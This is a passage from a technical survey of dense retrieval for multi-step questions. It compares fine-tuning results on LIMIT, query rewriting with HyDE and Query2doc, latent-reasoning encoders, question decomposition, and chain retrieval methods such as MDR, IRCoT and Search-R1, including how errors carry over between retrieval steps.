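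Another experiment used an artificial tree of terms, with vectors of three numbers. Standard training gave a recall of 66%. Including more distant pairs from the start raised this only to 70%, because recall improved on distant pairs but fell on exact matches. Standard training followed by training on the distant pairs gave 97%. The vectors had the same number of dimensions each time, so the space had room for a much better solution than standard training found.

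### What encoders learn from LIMIT

Three studies fine-tuned encoders on LIMIT and seemed to reach different conclusions. Each LIMIT query is a question about who likes a particular thing, and two of the 50,000 profiles are correct answers. Weller and colleagues trained an encoder on items that don't appear in the test. Recall@10 rose from near zero to at most 2.8%, and they concluded that unfamiliar text wasn't the main problem. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, raised Recall@10 from about 1% to 40% with the smallest Qwen3 encoder and concluded that unfamiliar text was the main problem. Wikum and colleagues' larger Qwen3 encoder learned its training queries perfectly but reached a recall of only 6.8% on the held-out ones.

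Much of the disagreement disappears once we compare the results with guessing. An encoder that has learned to return LIMIT's 46 relevant profiles for every query, without learning who likes what, would get a Recall@2 of 4.3% (2/46) and a Recall@50 of 100%.

| Encoder and training queries | Recall@2 | Recall@10 | Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, with the 46 profiles first | 4.3% | 21.7% | 100% |
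| S and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| S and colleagues, 800 of the 1,000 LIMIT queries | 4.8% | 18.0% | 100% |
| S and colleagues, 848 additional queries | 12.5% | 39.7% | 100% |
| S and colleagues, queries naming two items | 28.4% | 57.1% | 85.6% |
| Wikum and colleagues, 700 of the 1,000 LIMIT queries | 6.8% | – | – |

When S and colleagues split the LIMIT queries into training and test sets, as Wikum and colleagues did, their encoder did no better than guessing among the 46 profiles. It had learned which profiles tend to be right, but not which two fit a given item. With 848 additional queries it did better than guessing, though most of the rise in Recall@10 from 1% to 40% would still come from knowing the 46 profiles. Weller and colleagues' result was much lower, possibly because their training data didn't reveal these profiles. They also used a different encoder.

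LIMIT assigns items to pairs of profiles arbitrarily, so knowing who likes quokkas doesn't help find who likes apples. An encoder can answer a new query only if it has learned to match items with the profiles that list them. GTE-ModernColBERT can compare the vector for "quokkas" in the query with the vector for the same word in a profile. After Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned it, it reached 0.998 on the held-out queries.

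Single-vector encoders can also learn some of this matching if the training queries encourage it. S and colleagues got their best Recall@2 by training on queries that named two items, where a profile was right if it listed either one. These queries included the items used in the test, so S and colleagues also tested the encoders on a version of LIMIT with different items. The encoder trained on one-item queries found none of the right profiles there, even in the first 100 results. The one trained on two-item queries found 50%, compared with 7% for the encoder without fine-tuning. This supports S and colleagues' view that unfamiliar text is part of the problem, but their 40% on the original LIMIT is weak evidence for it.

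Training can make an encoder with one vector per text better at a narrow task, but here both kinds of training made it much worse at ordinary search. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web search queries, its Recall@100 fell from 63.1% to 38.1% after training on LIMIT, and to 22.8% after training on the two-item queries. GTE-ModernColBERT fell only from 83.0% to 82.0% after training on LIMIT.

### Drowning in documents

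Even a good query vector can fail as the collection grows, because more irrelevant passages could score above the right one. Researchers call this "drowning in documents." Earlier work cited in *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that dense retrievers deteriorate faster than keyword-based ones as the index grows.

S and colleagues explain it with a simple model. They observed that the scores of irrelevant passages for a query roughly follow a bell curve, so what matters is how far the relevant passages' average score lies above that curve's centre:

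$$G=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\sigma_-}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average scores of relevant and irrelevant passages, and $\sigma_-$ is the standard deviation of the irrelevant scores. The chance that a given irrelevant passage outscores a relevant one falls very quickly as G rises, but a larger collection contains more irrelevant passages that could do so.

In the model, each item has a random vector, and a profile's vector is the sum of its items' vectors, scaled to length 1. A query for one of 48 items gives a relevant profile a score of about $1/\sqrt{48}$, or 0.144. Irrelevant profiles' scores average 0, and with 1,024 dimensions their standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or 0.031. G is therefore about 4.6, and the chance that a particular irrelevant profile scores above 0.144 is about one in 500,000. On average, a collection of 50,000 irrelevant profiles would contain about 0.1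 that score this high, a collection of a million would contain about two, and a collection of a billion about 1,900.

Long passages make the problem worse because each fact contributes less to the vector. If every profile listed 12 items instead of 48, the relevant score would double. When each item has its own vector, a long list doesn't weaken the match in this way, which is why S and colleagues expect multi-vector retrieval to work better on large collections.

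As a first test on real text, they added a million MS MARCO passages to SciFact's 5,183, and a single-vector encoder's Recall@10 fell by roughly 20%. But drowning can't be the main reason for the failures on LIMIT. The model predicts few false matches among 50,000 profiles, yet the Qwen3 encoder had a Recall@2 of 0.8%. The single-vector encoders that Weller and colleagues tested also did badly on the version with only 46 profiles.

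In this model, longer vectors help by reducing random variation in the scores. With 2,048 dimensions, a billion profiles would contain about 0.03 false matches on average. Longer vectors wouldn't help with the Harlow question, though, because the passages that outrank the one on Mara Quint's birth do so by matching the question better, not by chance.

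## What does rewriting or splitting the question before searching gain?

A system can have a language model change the question before the search instead of changing the encoder. The model can guess at an answer, write out the reasoning needed to reach one, or split the question into simpler ones. It does this before any passages have been retrieved, so any name missing from the question has to come from the model's memory.

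### Searching with a made-up answer

HyDE, short for hypothetical document embeddings, dates from 2022. A language model writes a short passage that answers the question, and the facts in it may be wrong. The encoder turns this passage into a vector, and the system averages it with the question's own vector. As Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, the query vector for N written passages is

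$$v=\frac{1}{N+1}\Big(g(q)+\sum_{k=1}^{N}g(d_k)\Big)$$

where g is the encoder, q the question and $d_k$ a written passage. The idea is that a made-up answer looks more like the real passage than the question does. Query2doc, from 2023, adds the written passage to the text of the question instead of averaging vectors.

Suppose each embedding has three coordinates: one for architects' births, one for Jørn Utzon and one for another architect, Eero Saarinen. If we ignore the building, the question "Where was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" has the vector (1, 0, 0). The passages on the births of Utzon, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and Saarinen, (0.6, 0, 0.8), both have a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the question.

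If the model writes that Utzon was born in Copenhagen, the passage it writes has about the same vector as the real passage about him. Averaging that vector with the question's gives (0.8, 0.4, 0), and Utzon's passage now scores 0.89 and Saarinen's 0.54. If the model names Saarinen instead, the two scores swap. Utzon's passage then scores lower than it did with the question alone and far below Saarinen's, a failure researchers call query drift.

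*Beyond One-Shot Expansion* (Yun and Kim, 2026) tested both methods on multi-step questions. It used the encoder e5-large-v2 throughout, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, wrote the passages.

| Query | MuSiQue, Recall@5 | MuSiQue, complete coverage@10 | HotpotQA, Recall@5 | HotpotQA, complete coverage@10 | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Recall@5 | 2WikiMultiHopQA, complete coverage@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
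| Question alone | 52.2% | 27.1% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 72.2% | 51.0% |
| HyDE | 54.2% | 31.3% | 82.4% | 82.6% | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| Query2doc | 45.7% | 26.9% | 82.2% | 81.8% | 67.2% | 43.4% |

HyDE helped slightly on MuSiQue but hurt results on the other two benchmarks, while Query2doc lowered every score. On HotpotQA, the losses may occur because the questions often already share rare words with both gold passages, so the model's guess can add little. A larger model might do better because it has learned more facts.

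### Does the model have to know the answer already?

If HyDE works only when the model remembers the answer, it's of little use for private documents. Yoon and colleagues tested whether it depends on such memory using fact-checking, where the search has to find evidence for or against a claim. Seven language models wrote passages for the claims in three datasets. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether any sentence in a passage followed from the gold evidence, which would suggest that the model that wrote it knew the evidence from training.

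On FEVER, a set of claims about facts in Wikipedia, 83.5% of the passages written by GPT-4o-mini contained such a sentence. HyDE's Recall@5 was 40.0% for the claims with these passages and 23.4% for the others. The encoder alone reached 26.8% over all claims, so HyDE seemed to help only when the model could already produce the evidence. The other datasets and models mostly followed the same pattern. But this compares each group with the encoder's average over all claims. The claims for which the models couldn't produce the evidence may also be harder to search for without HyDE, so their lower recall doesn't prove that HyDE made the search worse.

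Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in their study of question answering, *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*. They first asked a language model each question and grouped the questions by whether it answered correctly. Within each group, they compared searches with and without a model-written passage. The table shows the change in nDCG@10 for the dense retriever Contriever, with Llama 3 8B writing the passages as in Query2doc.

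| Dataset | Model didn't know the answer | Model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −2.3 | +2.5 |
| TriviaQA | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | −10.0 | −1.9 |
| MS MARCO (web search) | −14.1 | −8.2 |

The written passages did worse on all four datasets when the model didn't know the answer, and on two of them they hurt results even when the model knew it. The model's knowledge mattered less with BM25, which gained 7.4 points on Natural Questions when the model didn't know the answer and 9.4 when it did, probably because a wrong answer can still contain useful words.

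So memorised answers account for part of the gain, and for dense retrieval on Natural Questions and TriviaQA they seem to account for nearly all of it. Neither study used a multi-step benchmark. A model that knows the bridge entity but not the final answer could still improve a multi-step search, and sorting questions by the final answer would not reveal this.

Rewording a question takes less knowledge than answering it. In Abe and colleagues' tests, when the language model didn't know the answer, paraphrases from a model trained to reword queries did less damage than passages written by the language model. But a paraphrase can't add the missing name, and it can still cause drift. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) found that 95% of rewrites replaced some of the query's words, whether or not the search improved. Searches tended to get worse when the rewrite replaced specialist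 terms that the relevant documents used. Even choosing perfectly which queries to rewrite would have gained only about three percentage points.

Abe and colleagues found that adding keywords from a language model to the more ambiguous queries in a web search collection raised BM25's nDCG@10 by 11.3 points but lowered its Recall@100 by 17.4. The model tended to expand the most popular meaning of a query, which improved the top results but pushed out documents on the other meanings.

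### BRIGHT and written-out reasoning

Some queries are missing a concept rather than a name. The BRIGHT benchmark collects 1,384 such queries from fields such as economics, psychology, mathematics and coding. *QReason* (2026) explains that the relevant documents are often connected only implicitly to the query. A coding question may require understanding what a program does, and a mathematical one may need a theorem it doesn't mention. The queries are long, averaging about 240 word pieces, and the collections hold about 1.1 million documents.

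A language model can work out what such a query is about before the system searches. A typical prompt, from *LaSER* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has the model identify the essential problem, describe what information would help and draft an answer. The system then searches with both the query and the model's text. *Learning When to Think* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several retrievers with and without such text. The table gives the average nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, over BRIGHT's 12 categories.

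| Retriever | Query alone | With text from GPT-4 | With text from Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.5 | 27.0 | 12.9 |
| SBERT | 14.9 | 17.8 | 12.6 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 17.9 | 23.3 | 15.2 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 24.4 | 29.9 | – |
| DIVER-4B | 28.9 | 32.1 | – |

BM25 gained most from GPT-4's text, presumably because it needs matching words and the reasoning supplied them. On biology questions, its score rose from 18.9 to 53.6. ReasonIR and DIVER, two encoders trained for queries that need reasoning, also improved, but by less. On LeetCode programming problems, however, BM25 fell from 24.4 to 19.3 and DIVER from 37.6 to 33.5. Text from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, made all three retrievers in the comparison worse.

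These gains don't carry over to every multi-step question, because a strong language model has usually learned general concepts and theorems but not details such as who approved the Harlow bridge.

Too much reasoning can also make the search worse. Luo, Zhao and colleagues built AURA, which uses a single 4-billion-parameter model to write the reasoning and encode it. After each sentence, AURA computes a new query vector, and a small added network estimates how well this vector separates relevant documents from similar irrelevant ones. When the estimate stops rising, AURA stops reasoning and searches with the vector that had the highest estimate.

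With this rule, AURA wrote 2.8 reasoning steps on average and scored 34.7 on BRIGHT, compared with 9.5 steps and a score of 33.0 when it always finished its reasoning. Stopping early also cut the time per query from 4.6 seconds to 0.76. On one query about insects and LED lights, the early steps identified the relevant distinction between a behaviour's immediate and evolutionary causes. Later steps added background on evolution and insect ecology that was correct but made the query drift towards irrelevant documents on those subjects.

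AURA reached 37.2 when it could choose among many candidate steps. Search agents, which revise their queries after reading results, score much higher. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reports an average of 53.4 for an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini, just ahead of another agent at 52.9.

### Reasoning inside the encoder

Writing out the reasoning takes far longer than encoding a query. LaSER, released in March 2026, is meant to keep the benefit of reasoning without producing any text. Its encoder is a language model that adds three vectors, called "latent thinking tokens", to the query.

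To produce each one, the model computes how likely every word in its vocabulary is to come next. LaSER then averages the vectors of all the words, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the result back in as the next input, whereas ordinary text generation would pick one word. After three steps, it averages the model's internal states from those steps to get the query vector.

During training, the same model also encodes the query together with reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini. Jin and colleagues train the model to give documents similar relative scores without the written reasoning. They apply this training to the final vector and to each thinking step, which they pair with a point in the written reasoning.

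Two later systems change this design. In *SHIFT*, Luo, Li and colleagues (July 2026) found that LaSER's three internal states were nearly identical, with cosines close to 1, and that each one alone retrieved about equally well, so it's hard to describe them as three steps of reasoning. SHIFT also uses three steps, but it trains them to reproduce the written reasoning word by word, then learns how much weight to give each step.

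*Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) describes RGLT, a system that adds 16 fixed tokens to the query and processes them all at once, in four groups. Training compares the groups with successive stages of the written reasoning. If a stage moves relevant documents up the ranking, the matching group has to produce a similar improvement.

The next table compares these encoders on BRIGHT. The plain encoder uses the same language model and training data but has no reasoning steps. Zhou, Yu and colleagues measured the times with the 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

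| Method | nDCG@10, Qwen3 0.6B | nDCG@10, Qwen3 8B | Time per query, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain encoder | 18.3 | 25.7 | 21.5 ms |
| Plain encoder with rewritten queries | 22.4 | 28.1 | 4,000 ms |
| LaSER | 23.1 | 29.3 | 32.5 ms |
| SHIFT | 25.0 | 31.0 | – |
| RGLT | – | 34.2 | 24.0 ms |

LaSER gained 3.6 points over the plain 8B encoder but took about 50% more time. SHIFT probably takes about as long as LaSER because it uses the same number of steps. RGLT gained 8.5 points and took 12% more time. LaSER beat rewriting with both Qwen3 models but not with Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored 24.4 and rewriting scored 26.9.

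Much of the progress comes from the training data. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose encoder, scores 14.0 on BRIGHT. The plain encoder reached 25.7 after training on about 82,000 queries that need reasoning. That gain is larger than what any of the three systems then added. The training queries came from 12 domains, and Jin and colleagues count BRIGHT as a test within those domains.

RGLT's lead is also less certain than it looks. RGLT's figure for the plain encoder matches the one in Jin and colleagues' paper, where training went through the data once with one difficult wrong document per query. RGLT was trained on the data three times, with three such documents per query. In RGLT's own tests, a simpler version that used the last added token without the ranking comparison scored 30.9.

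BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for research agents, resembles multi-step search more closely because its questions combine clues from several documents. The gains were smaller on this benchmark. Recall@5 with the 8B model was 11.3% for the plain encoder, 11.7% for LaSER and 13.4% for RGLT.

### Splitting the question

Decomposition uses a language model to split the question into sub-questions, without guessing the answer. The system searches for each sub-question separately, then merges the results. If the sub-questions don't depend on each other, the searches can run at the same time.

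The simplest way to merge the sub-questions' search results is to take the top few passages from each list. Another way is to give each passage its best score from any sub-question, but scores from different sub-questions aren't on the same scale, so passages for one sub-question can crowd out the rest. Yun and Kim therefore add a bonus for passages that match a sub-question better than any passage chosen so far.

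Suppose the passage already chosen scores 0.9 for one sub-question and 0.3 for another. A candidate with scores of 0.88 and 0.3 improves on neither score, so it gets no bonus and its total is 0.88. A candidate with scores of 0.2 and 0.7 improves on the second score by 0.4, so its total is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 and it comes next. In Yun and Kim's full system, this bonus raised complete coverage@10 on MuSiQue from 54.6% to 57.0%.

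Splitting a question before the search can work if each part contains the name the search needs. "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" splits into one question about each player, and each question includes the player's name. "Where was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" splits into "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?" and "Where was that architect born?" The first is easy to search for, but the second is too vague because it names neither the architect nor the building. A model can replace "that architect" with "Jørn Utzon" before the search only if it learned the name in training, which is the same limit HyDE has.

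For questions that mix the two forms, a system can write only some of the sub-questions in advance. For example, it can ask who directed each of two films, but not yet when those directors were born. The system in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) first classifies the question, then splits it in a single step if it directly compares things that it names and uses a multi-step split otherwise.

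### Where splitting has the most to gain

Comparison questions are the easiest to split in advance, but they need it least. In *Verification Without Sufficiency*, Kumar (2026) measured how well cosine scores from a small BGE encoder separate gold passages from the wrong ones supplied with them when the question is left undivided. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A compositional question follows a chain of stated facts, while an inference question leaves the extra step implicit in a single word such as "grandfather".

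| Question type | Gold passages without the answer | Gold passages with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, comparison | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| HotpotQA, bridge | 0.927 | 0.796 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, comparison | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, compositional | 0.979 | 0.708 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, inference | 0.972 | 0.683 |

For comparison questions, searching with the whole question already finds both passages almost perfectly, at least among ten candidates. Splitting could help more in a large collection, where many passages might match one of the names. For the other question types, the passage with the answer is the hard one to find.

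Kumar also tested whether splitting the question helps to recognise the passages for later steps in MuSiQue, using an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, instead of cosine scores. The AUC was 0.546 with the original question, barely better than chance, and 0.533 with sub-questions that Qwen2.5-7B wrote without reading anything. It rose to 0.637 when Qwen could first read the top retrieved passage, and to 0.840 with MuSiQue's own sub-questions. Good sub-questions therefore helped a lot, but Qwen couldn't write them from the question alone. The same pattern seems likely for cosine search, because a vague sub-question would lack the same information.

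No controlled test seems to compare split and undivided dense searches for each question type. *Resource-Friendly Dynamic Enhancement Chain for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) reports that its decomposition method answered comparison questions better than compositional and inference questions. This result fits the argument, but comparison questions may simply be easier, since many have only two possible answers.

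### A trained question splitter

Poor splitting can also cause failures, and training can reduce these. In *SEARCH-R*, Fu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini split each of 2,000 MuSiQue questions in two ways, and had the system answer the sub-questions in order. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 300 of the splits that led to the right final answer. They then improved this model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it based on how closely the final answer matched the correct one.

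On MuSiQue, the trained splitter raised the answers' F1 score from 35.2 to 43.6 when Llama 3.1 8B wrote them, and from 53.2 to 55.7 when GPT-4o-mini did. With GPT-4o writing the answers, the trained splitter did about as well as using GPT-4o to split the questions (58.7 and 58.3), which suggests that splitting a question well doesn't require a very large model.

The gain over searching with the whole question was much larger. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, whole-question search had an F1 score of 29.8. SEARCH-R scored 48.8 with ordinary dense retrieval, and 55.7 after Fu and colleagues added a method that favours passages in which the question's names are central.

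But SEARCH-R searches for some sub-questions only after answering earlier ones. One of its test questions is about the cast of the film *Grown Ups*. It asks who plays the wife of a man it identifies only as the producer of another film, *Here Comes the Boom*. The trained model's second sub-question is "Who plays the wife of this producer in Grown Ups?" SEARCH-R finds that the producer is Kevin James, then puts his name into that sub-question before searching again. Its results therefore combine the benefits of splitting the question and of reading retrieved text between searches, and Fu and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

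Yun and Kim's experiments give a rough idea of how much it helps to write extra queries before searching, and to write more after reading the results. On MuSiQue, searching with the question alone gave a complete coverage@10 of 27.1%. Adding queries that a language model wrote from the question, along with better ranking of the results, raised this to 36.5%. When the model also wrote new queries after reading the earlier results, over four rounds in total, coverage reached 57.0%.

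## How does searching in steps find later facts, and where do errors build up?

A system with no prior information about Mara Quint can still find the name in the passage about the Harlow bridge. It searches with the question, uses the results to form a new query and searches again, until it can answer or reaches a limit. This is called chain retrieval, and systems differ mainly in how they form the next query. Some run the question through an encoder again, together with the passages found so far. Others use a language model to write the next query in words.

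Either way, each search depends on what the earlier ones found. In the Harlow example, the top result for the original question was passage C, which is about the birth of a different bridge engineer. A system that reads only the top result would base its next query on the wrong engineer.

### Encoding the question with the passages found so far

Multi-hop dense retrieval (MDR) is an early system of the first kind. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, built it for HotpotQA, whose questions need two passages, so it always searches twice. The first query is the question alone. For the second, MDR adds the text of a retrieved passage to the question and encodes them together. It does this for several first passages and ranks the resulting pairs by the sum of the dot products from the two searches. This procedure, called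 beam search, can rank a pair first even if its first passage wasn't the top result.

In training, the encoder learns to match the question with the first gold passage, and the question plus that passage with the second. HotpotQA doesn't say which passage comes first, so Xiong and colleagues assumed that the one containing the answer comes last.

MDR's top two passages were both gold for 65.9% of the questions, compared with 25.2% for a single search by a DPR-style retriever. When Xiong and colleagues ignored the order of the passages in training, MDR's figure fell to 17.6%. They also checked 50 bridge questions on which MDR was scored as wrong even with a reranker. For half of them, MDR had found another pair of passages that answered the question, so the benchmark understates how well MDR works.

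The encoder has to do more than add the new passage to the query. Averaging the vectors of the Harlow question, (0.8, 0.6, 0), and passage A, (0.8, 0, 0.6), and scaling the result to length 1 gives about (0.88, 0.33, 0.33). This vector mostly represents bridges, which are no longer relevant to the search, so passage C still scores 0.80 with it, while passage B, on Quint's birth, scores only 0.46.

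Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TreeHop*, build this idea into a formula:

$$q_{\text{next}}=q-p+g(q,p)$$

Here q is the current query vector, p is the vector of a retrieved passage and g is a small trained network. The subtraction removes what the query and the passage have in common. For the Harlow question and passage A, it gives (0, 0.6, −0.6). This vector has no bridge component, but its negative third component lowers the similarity score of any passage about Quint. The network then has to add (0, 0, 1.4) to produce (0, 0.6, 0.8), the vector for "Where was Mara Quint born?"

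TreeHop doesn't reread the text, which makes it very fast, but its results are mixed. On chain questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, two rounds found 61.6% of the gold passages while returning 8.6 passages on average, compared with 53.2% for a single search returning ten. On MuSiQue, TreeHop found 48.0% with 8.1 passages, compared with 53.8% for a single search returning ten. Li and colleagues suggest that MuSiQue often requires combining several passages, whereas TreeHop builds each new query from only one. They also trained it only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so what it learned may not transfer to MuSiQue.

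### Having a language model write the next query

In *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) introduced IRCoT, in which a language model reasons one sentence at a time and each sentence becomes the next search query. One of their questions is in what country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The first search finds a passage about the roller coaster that doesn't name the country. The model uses this passage to write that Mack Rides made the ride, and a search with that sentence can find the company. IRCoT stops when a sentence contains "answer is" or after eight steps.

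With GPT-3 writing the sentences, IRCoT raised recall over a single search by 11.3 points on HotpotQA, 12.5 on MuSiQue and 22.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Both methods retrieved at most 15 passages. The retriever was BM25, so the benefit of reading between searches isn't specific to embeddings. Self-Ask, also from 2022, has the language model write follow-up questions instead. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the original version sent those questions to Google.

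These methods only prompt the model, and a weak model may reason badly or stop too soon. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B answered 13.3% of HotpotQA questions exactly right with IRCoT, compared with 29.9% after a single search.

Search-R1 trains the model to search. The model reasons in writing and can put a query between two markers at any point. The system then runs the search, inserts the top three passages into the text and lets the model continue until it gives an answer or runs out of turns. The model practises on many questions, and reinforcement learning makes the behaviour that led to a correct final answer more likely. The model gets no separate reward for a good query, yet it learned to search more often as training went on. Jin and colleagues had the model learn only from text it had written itself. When they let it learn from the inserted passages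 too, its average score over seven benchmarks fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

On MuSiQue, the 7-billion-parameter version answered 19.6% of the questions exactly right, compared with 7.2% for IRCoT and 5.8% for a single search with the same base model family. These figures are low partly because the search covered all of Wikipedia. The model had trained on HotpotQA and single-step questions but still had some success on MuSiQue, which it hadn't seen.

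Writing a query in words may work no better than encoding the passage directly, as MDR does. Xiong and colleagues took 100 bridge questions that people had split into sub-questions and put the correct name into the second one. Searching with these ideal sub-questions placed both gold passages in the top two for 50.0% of the questions, compared with 54.9% for MDR. In the top ten, the sub-questions were one percentage point ahead. The sample is too small to separate the two methods, but it gives no sign that not writing out the name hurt MDR's results much. Xiong and colleagues suspect that splitting a question can also remove details that would have helped one of the searches.

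### How one mistake leads to the next

Sidiropoulos and colleagues noted in 2021 that retrieval errors carry over from one step to the next. One of their questions asks for the defence counsel of a German woman who underwent Catholic exorcism rites in the year before her death. A version of MDR that they trained on one small GPU first retrieved a passage on the wrong woman, an alleged Austrian witch named Maria Pauer. The second search built on that passage and retrieved one on a canon lawyer who died in 1539.

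The passage on the right woman, Anneliese Michel, repeats the question's wording almost exactly. A retriever that used BM25 and a reranker for the first step and dense retrieval for the second found both gold passages for this question. It ranked both gold passages in the top two for 59.9% of all questions, compared with 44.0% for the small-GPU version of MDR. But keyword matching can also lead to the wrong first passage. For a question about which Golden Globe Award actor starred in *Little Fugitive*, this retriever matched the name of the award and began with Ali MacGraw instead of the film.

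Qiu and colleagues measured how common such errors are. They trained the smallest Qwen3 encoder on 1,800 MuSiQue questions in the same way as MDR, always using gold passages as the earlier results. They then ran it for four steps on each of 1,000 test questions, adding the top new passage to the query at each step. They call the question and the passages retrieved so far a state, and a state is contaminated if at least one of its passages isn't gold.

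On four-step questions, 19% of the states were contaminated at the second step, 70% at the third and 89% at the fourth. The retriever found a missing gold passage 67% of the time from a clean state and 28% of the time from a contaminated one. This difference also appears among questions of the same length, so longer questions don't explain it. The rates were 71% and 33% on two-step questions, and 57% and 19% on four-step questions.

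If each step succeeds 67% of the time independently of the others, three steps in a row succeed with a probability of 0.67³, or about 30%. A retriever that can take four steps on a three-step question can afford one mistake. If a mistake had no effect on the later steps, it would complete about 60% of such questions. But if the success rate falls to 28% after a mistake, the probability of finding three gold passages in four steps is only

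$$0.67^3+0.67^2\cdot 0.33\cdot 0.28+0.67\cdot 0.33\cdot 0.28^2+0.33\cdot 0.28^3\approx 0.37$$

The first term covers chains with no mistake in the first three steps, and the others cover chains with a mistake at the third, second or first step. Qiu and colleagues measured 36.7% for three-step questions within the first five passages. The match is this close partly by luck, because the real rates vary between questions and the fifth passage gives one more chance.

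### Are the wrong passages to blame?

A retriever makes more mistakes on hard questions, and those questions would stay hard even if someone removed the wrong passages it had already retrieved. A low success rate after a mistake therefore doesn't prove that the mistake caused the next one.

Qiu and colleagues tested this by deleting the wrong passages from the query in 1,358 contaminated states and keeping the gold ones. The success rate rose from 20.8% to 32.1%. The initial rate is below 28% because this set also includes the extra steps that the retriever takes on shorter questions.

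The wrong text therefore lowers the retriever's success rate by about 11 points, which is a third of the rate it could reach without that text. But the rate for the cleaned states is still far below the 67% for states that were clean all along. Contamination explains about a quarter of the 46-point gap between 20.8% and 67%, and the rest comes from these states being harder.

### Training on the retriever's own mistakes

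A retriever trained only on gold passages never learns what to do after retrieving a wrong one. Qiu and colleagues changed this by letting the retriever produce part of its own training data. The idea comes from DAgger, a 2011 imitation-learning method.

Before each pass through the training data, Qiu and colleagues run the current encoder through a four-step chain for every training question, collect the states it reaches, and label each one with the earliest gold passage still missing. If the retriever had started the Harlow question with passage C, for example, the label would be passage A, and the encoder would learn to look for A even with C in the query. Other missing gold passages don't count as wrong answers, so the encoder isn't penalized for finding one early. These states make up half of the training data and states with only gold passages make up the other half, while the total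 amount of data stays the same.

Qiu and colleagues compared the two encoders on the same 3,403 states, taken from the chains of the encoder trained on gold passages. The table shows how often each encoder found a missing gold passage next.

| Wrong passages in the query | Trained on gold passages | Trained on its own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| One | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 14.5% | 29.2% |

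The training helped a lot after a mistake but made almost no difference in clean states. The test is somewhat unfair to the first encoder, since many of these states exist only because it had just failed. On states from the second encoder's chains, the second encoder's advantage was smaller, at 33.5% against 26.1% after one wrong passage and 24.2% against 20.0% after two or more. Deleting the wrong passages raised its success rate by only 2.2 points, which supports the explanation that it had learned to ignore most of the misleading text.

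Complete coverage@5 on MuSiQue rose from 44.6% to 50.5%. Inserting random wrong passages from a search among the gold ones achieved about half of this gain (47.9%) without running the retriever. Collecting the retriever's own mistakes once, at the start, gave 48.4%. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the rest of the gain comes from collecting new mistakes as the encoder changes. This is uncertain on MuSiQue because they trained each variant only once, and five further runs of the full method averaged 49.3%, 0.9 points above collecting mistakes once. The evidence is stronger for longer chains. On HotpotQA-Long, their version of HotpotQA with three to five steps, collecting new mistakes raised complete coverage@10 from 22.7% to 28.0%.

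Following several chains at once, as MDR does, is another way to recover from a bad first step. With four chains, the encoder trained on gold passages improved from 44.6% to 46.3%, but it encoded three times as many queries and still did worse than the other encoder did with a single chain.

Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues (2025), in *Q-RAG*, also train an encoder on its own chains, but with reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 if the chain ends with all the gold passages and 0 otherwise. The encoder learns to make the dot product of the state's vector and a passage's vector predict the reward that will follow from choosing that passage. A passage can therefore score high because it leads to the others, even if it doesn't resemble the question. After training on HotpotQA, Q-RAG found all the gold passages for 55% of MuSiQue questions, the same as Search-R1, although each question in this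 test came with only a small set of passages. Training took one GPU, whereas methods like Search-R1 typically use about eight. However, a single reward at the end gives the encoder little indication of which step went wrong, while Qiu and colleagues' labels correct every step.

### How the systems compare

Qiu and colleagues tested these systems on MuSiQue, HotpotQA-Long and a second benchmark they built with longer chains, 2Wiki-Long, which has 300 questions over 220,000 passages. One question is about the birthplace of a great-grandfather of Prince Andrew of Greece, and the search can reach him only through the prince's mother and maternal grandmother. Others compare three or four things that are each two steps away. For example, finding which of three films has the composer who died last requires six passages. The table reports complete coverage.

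| Retriever | MuSiQue, first 5 | MuSiQue, first 10 | HotpotQA-Long, first 10 | 2Wiki-Long, first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search, Qwen3 0.6B | 18.9% | 27.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| MDR | 31.9% | 38.3% | 14.7% | 14.3% |
| Q-RAG | 36.2% | 44.9% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Search-R1 | 36.5% | 49.5% | 25.7% | 37.0% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 49.3% | 59.8% | 29.6% | 32.8% |

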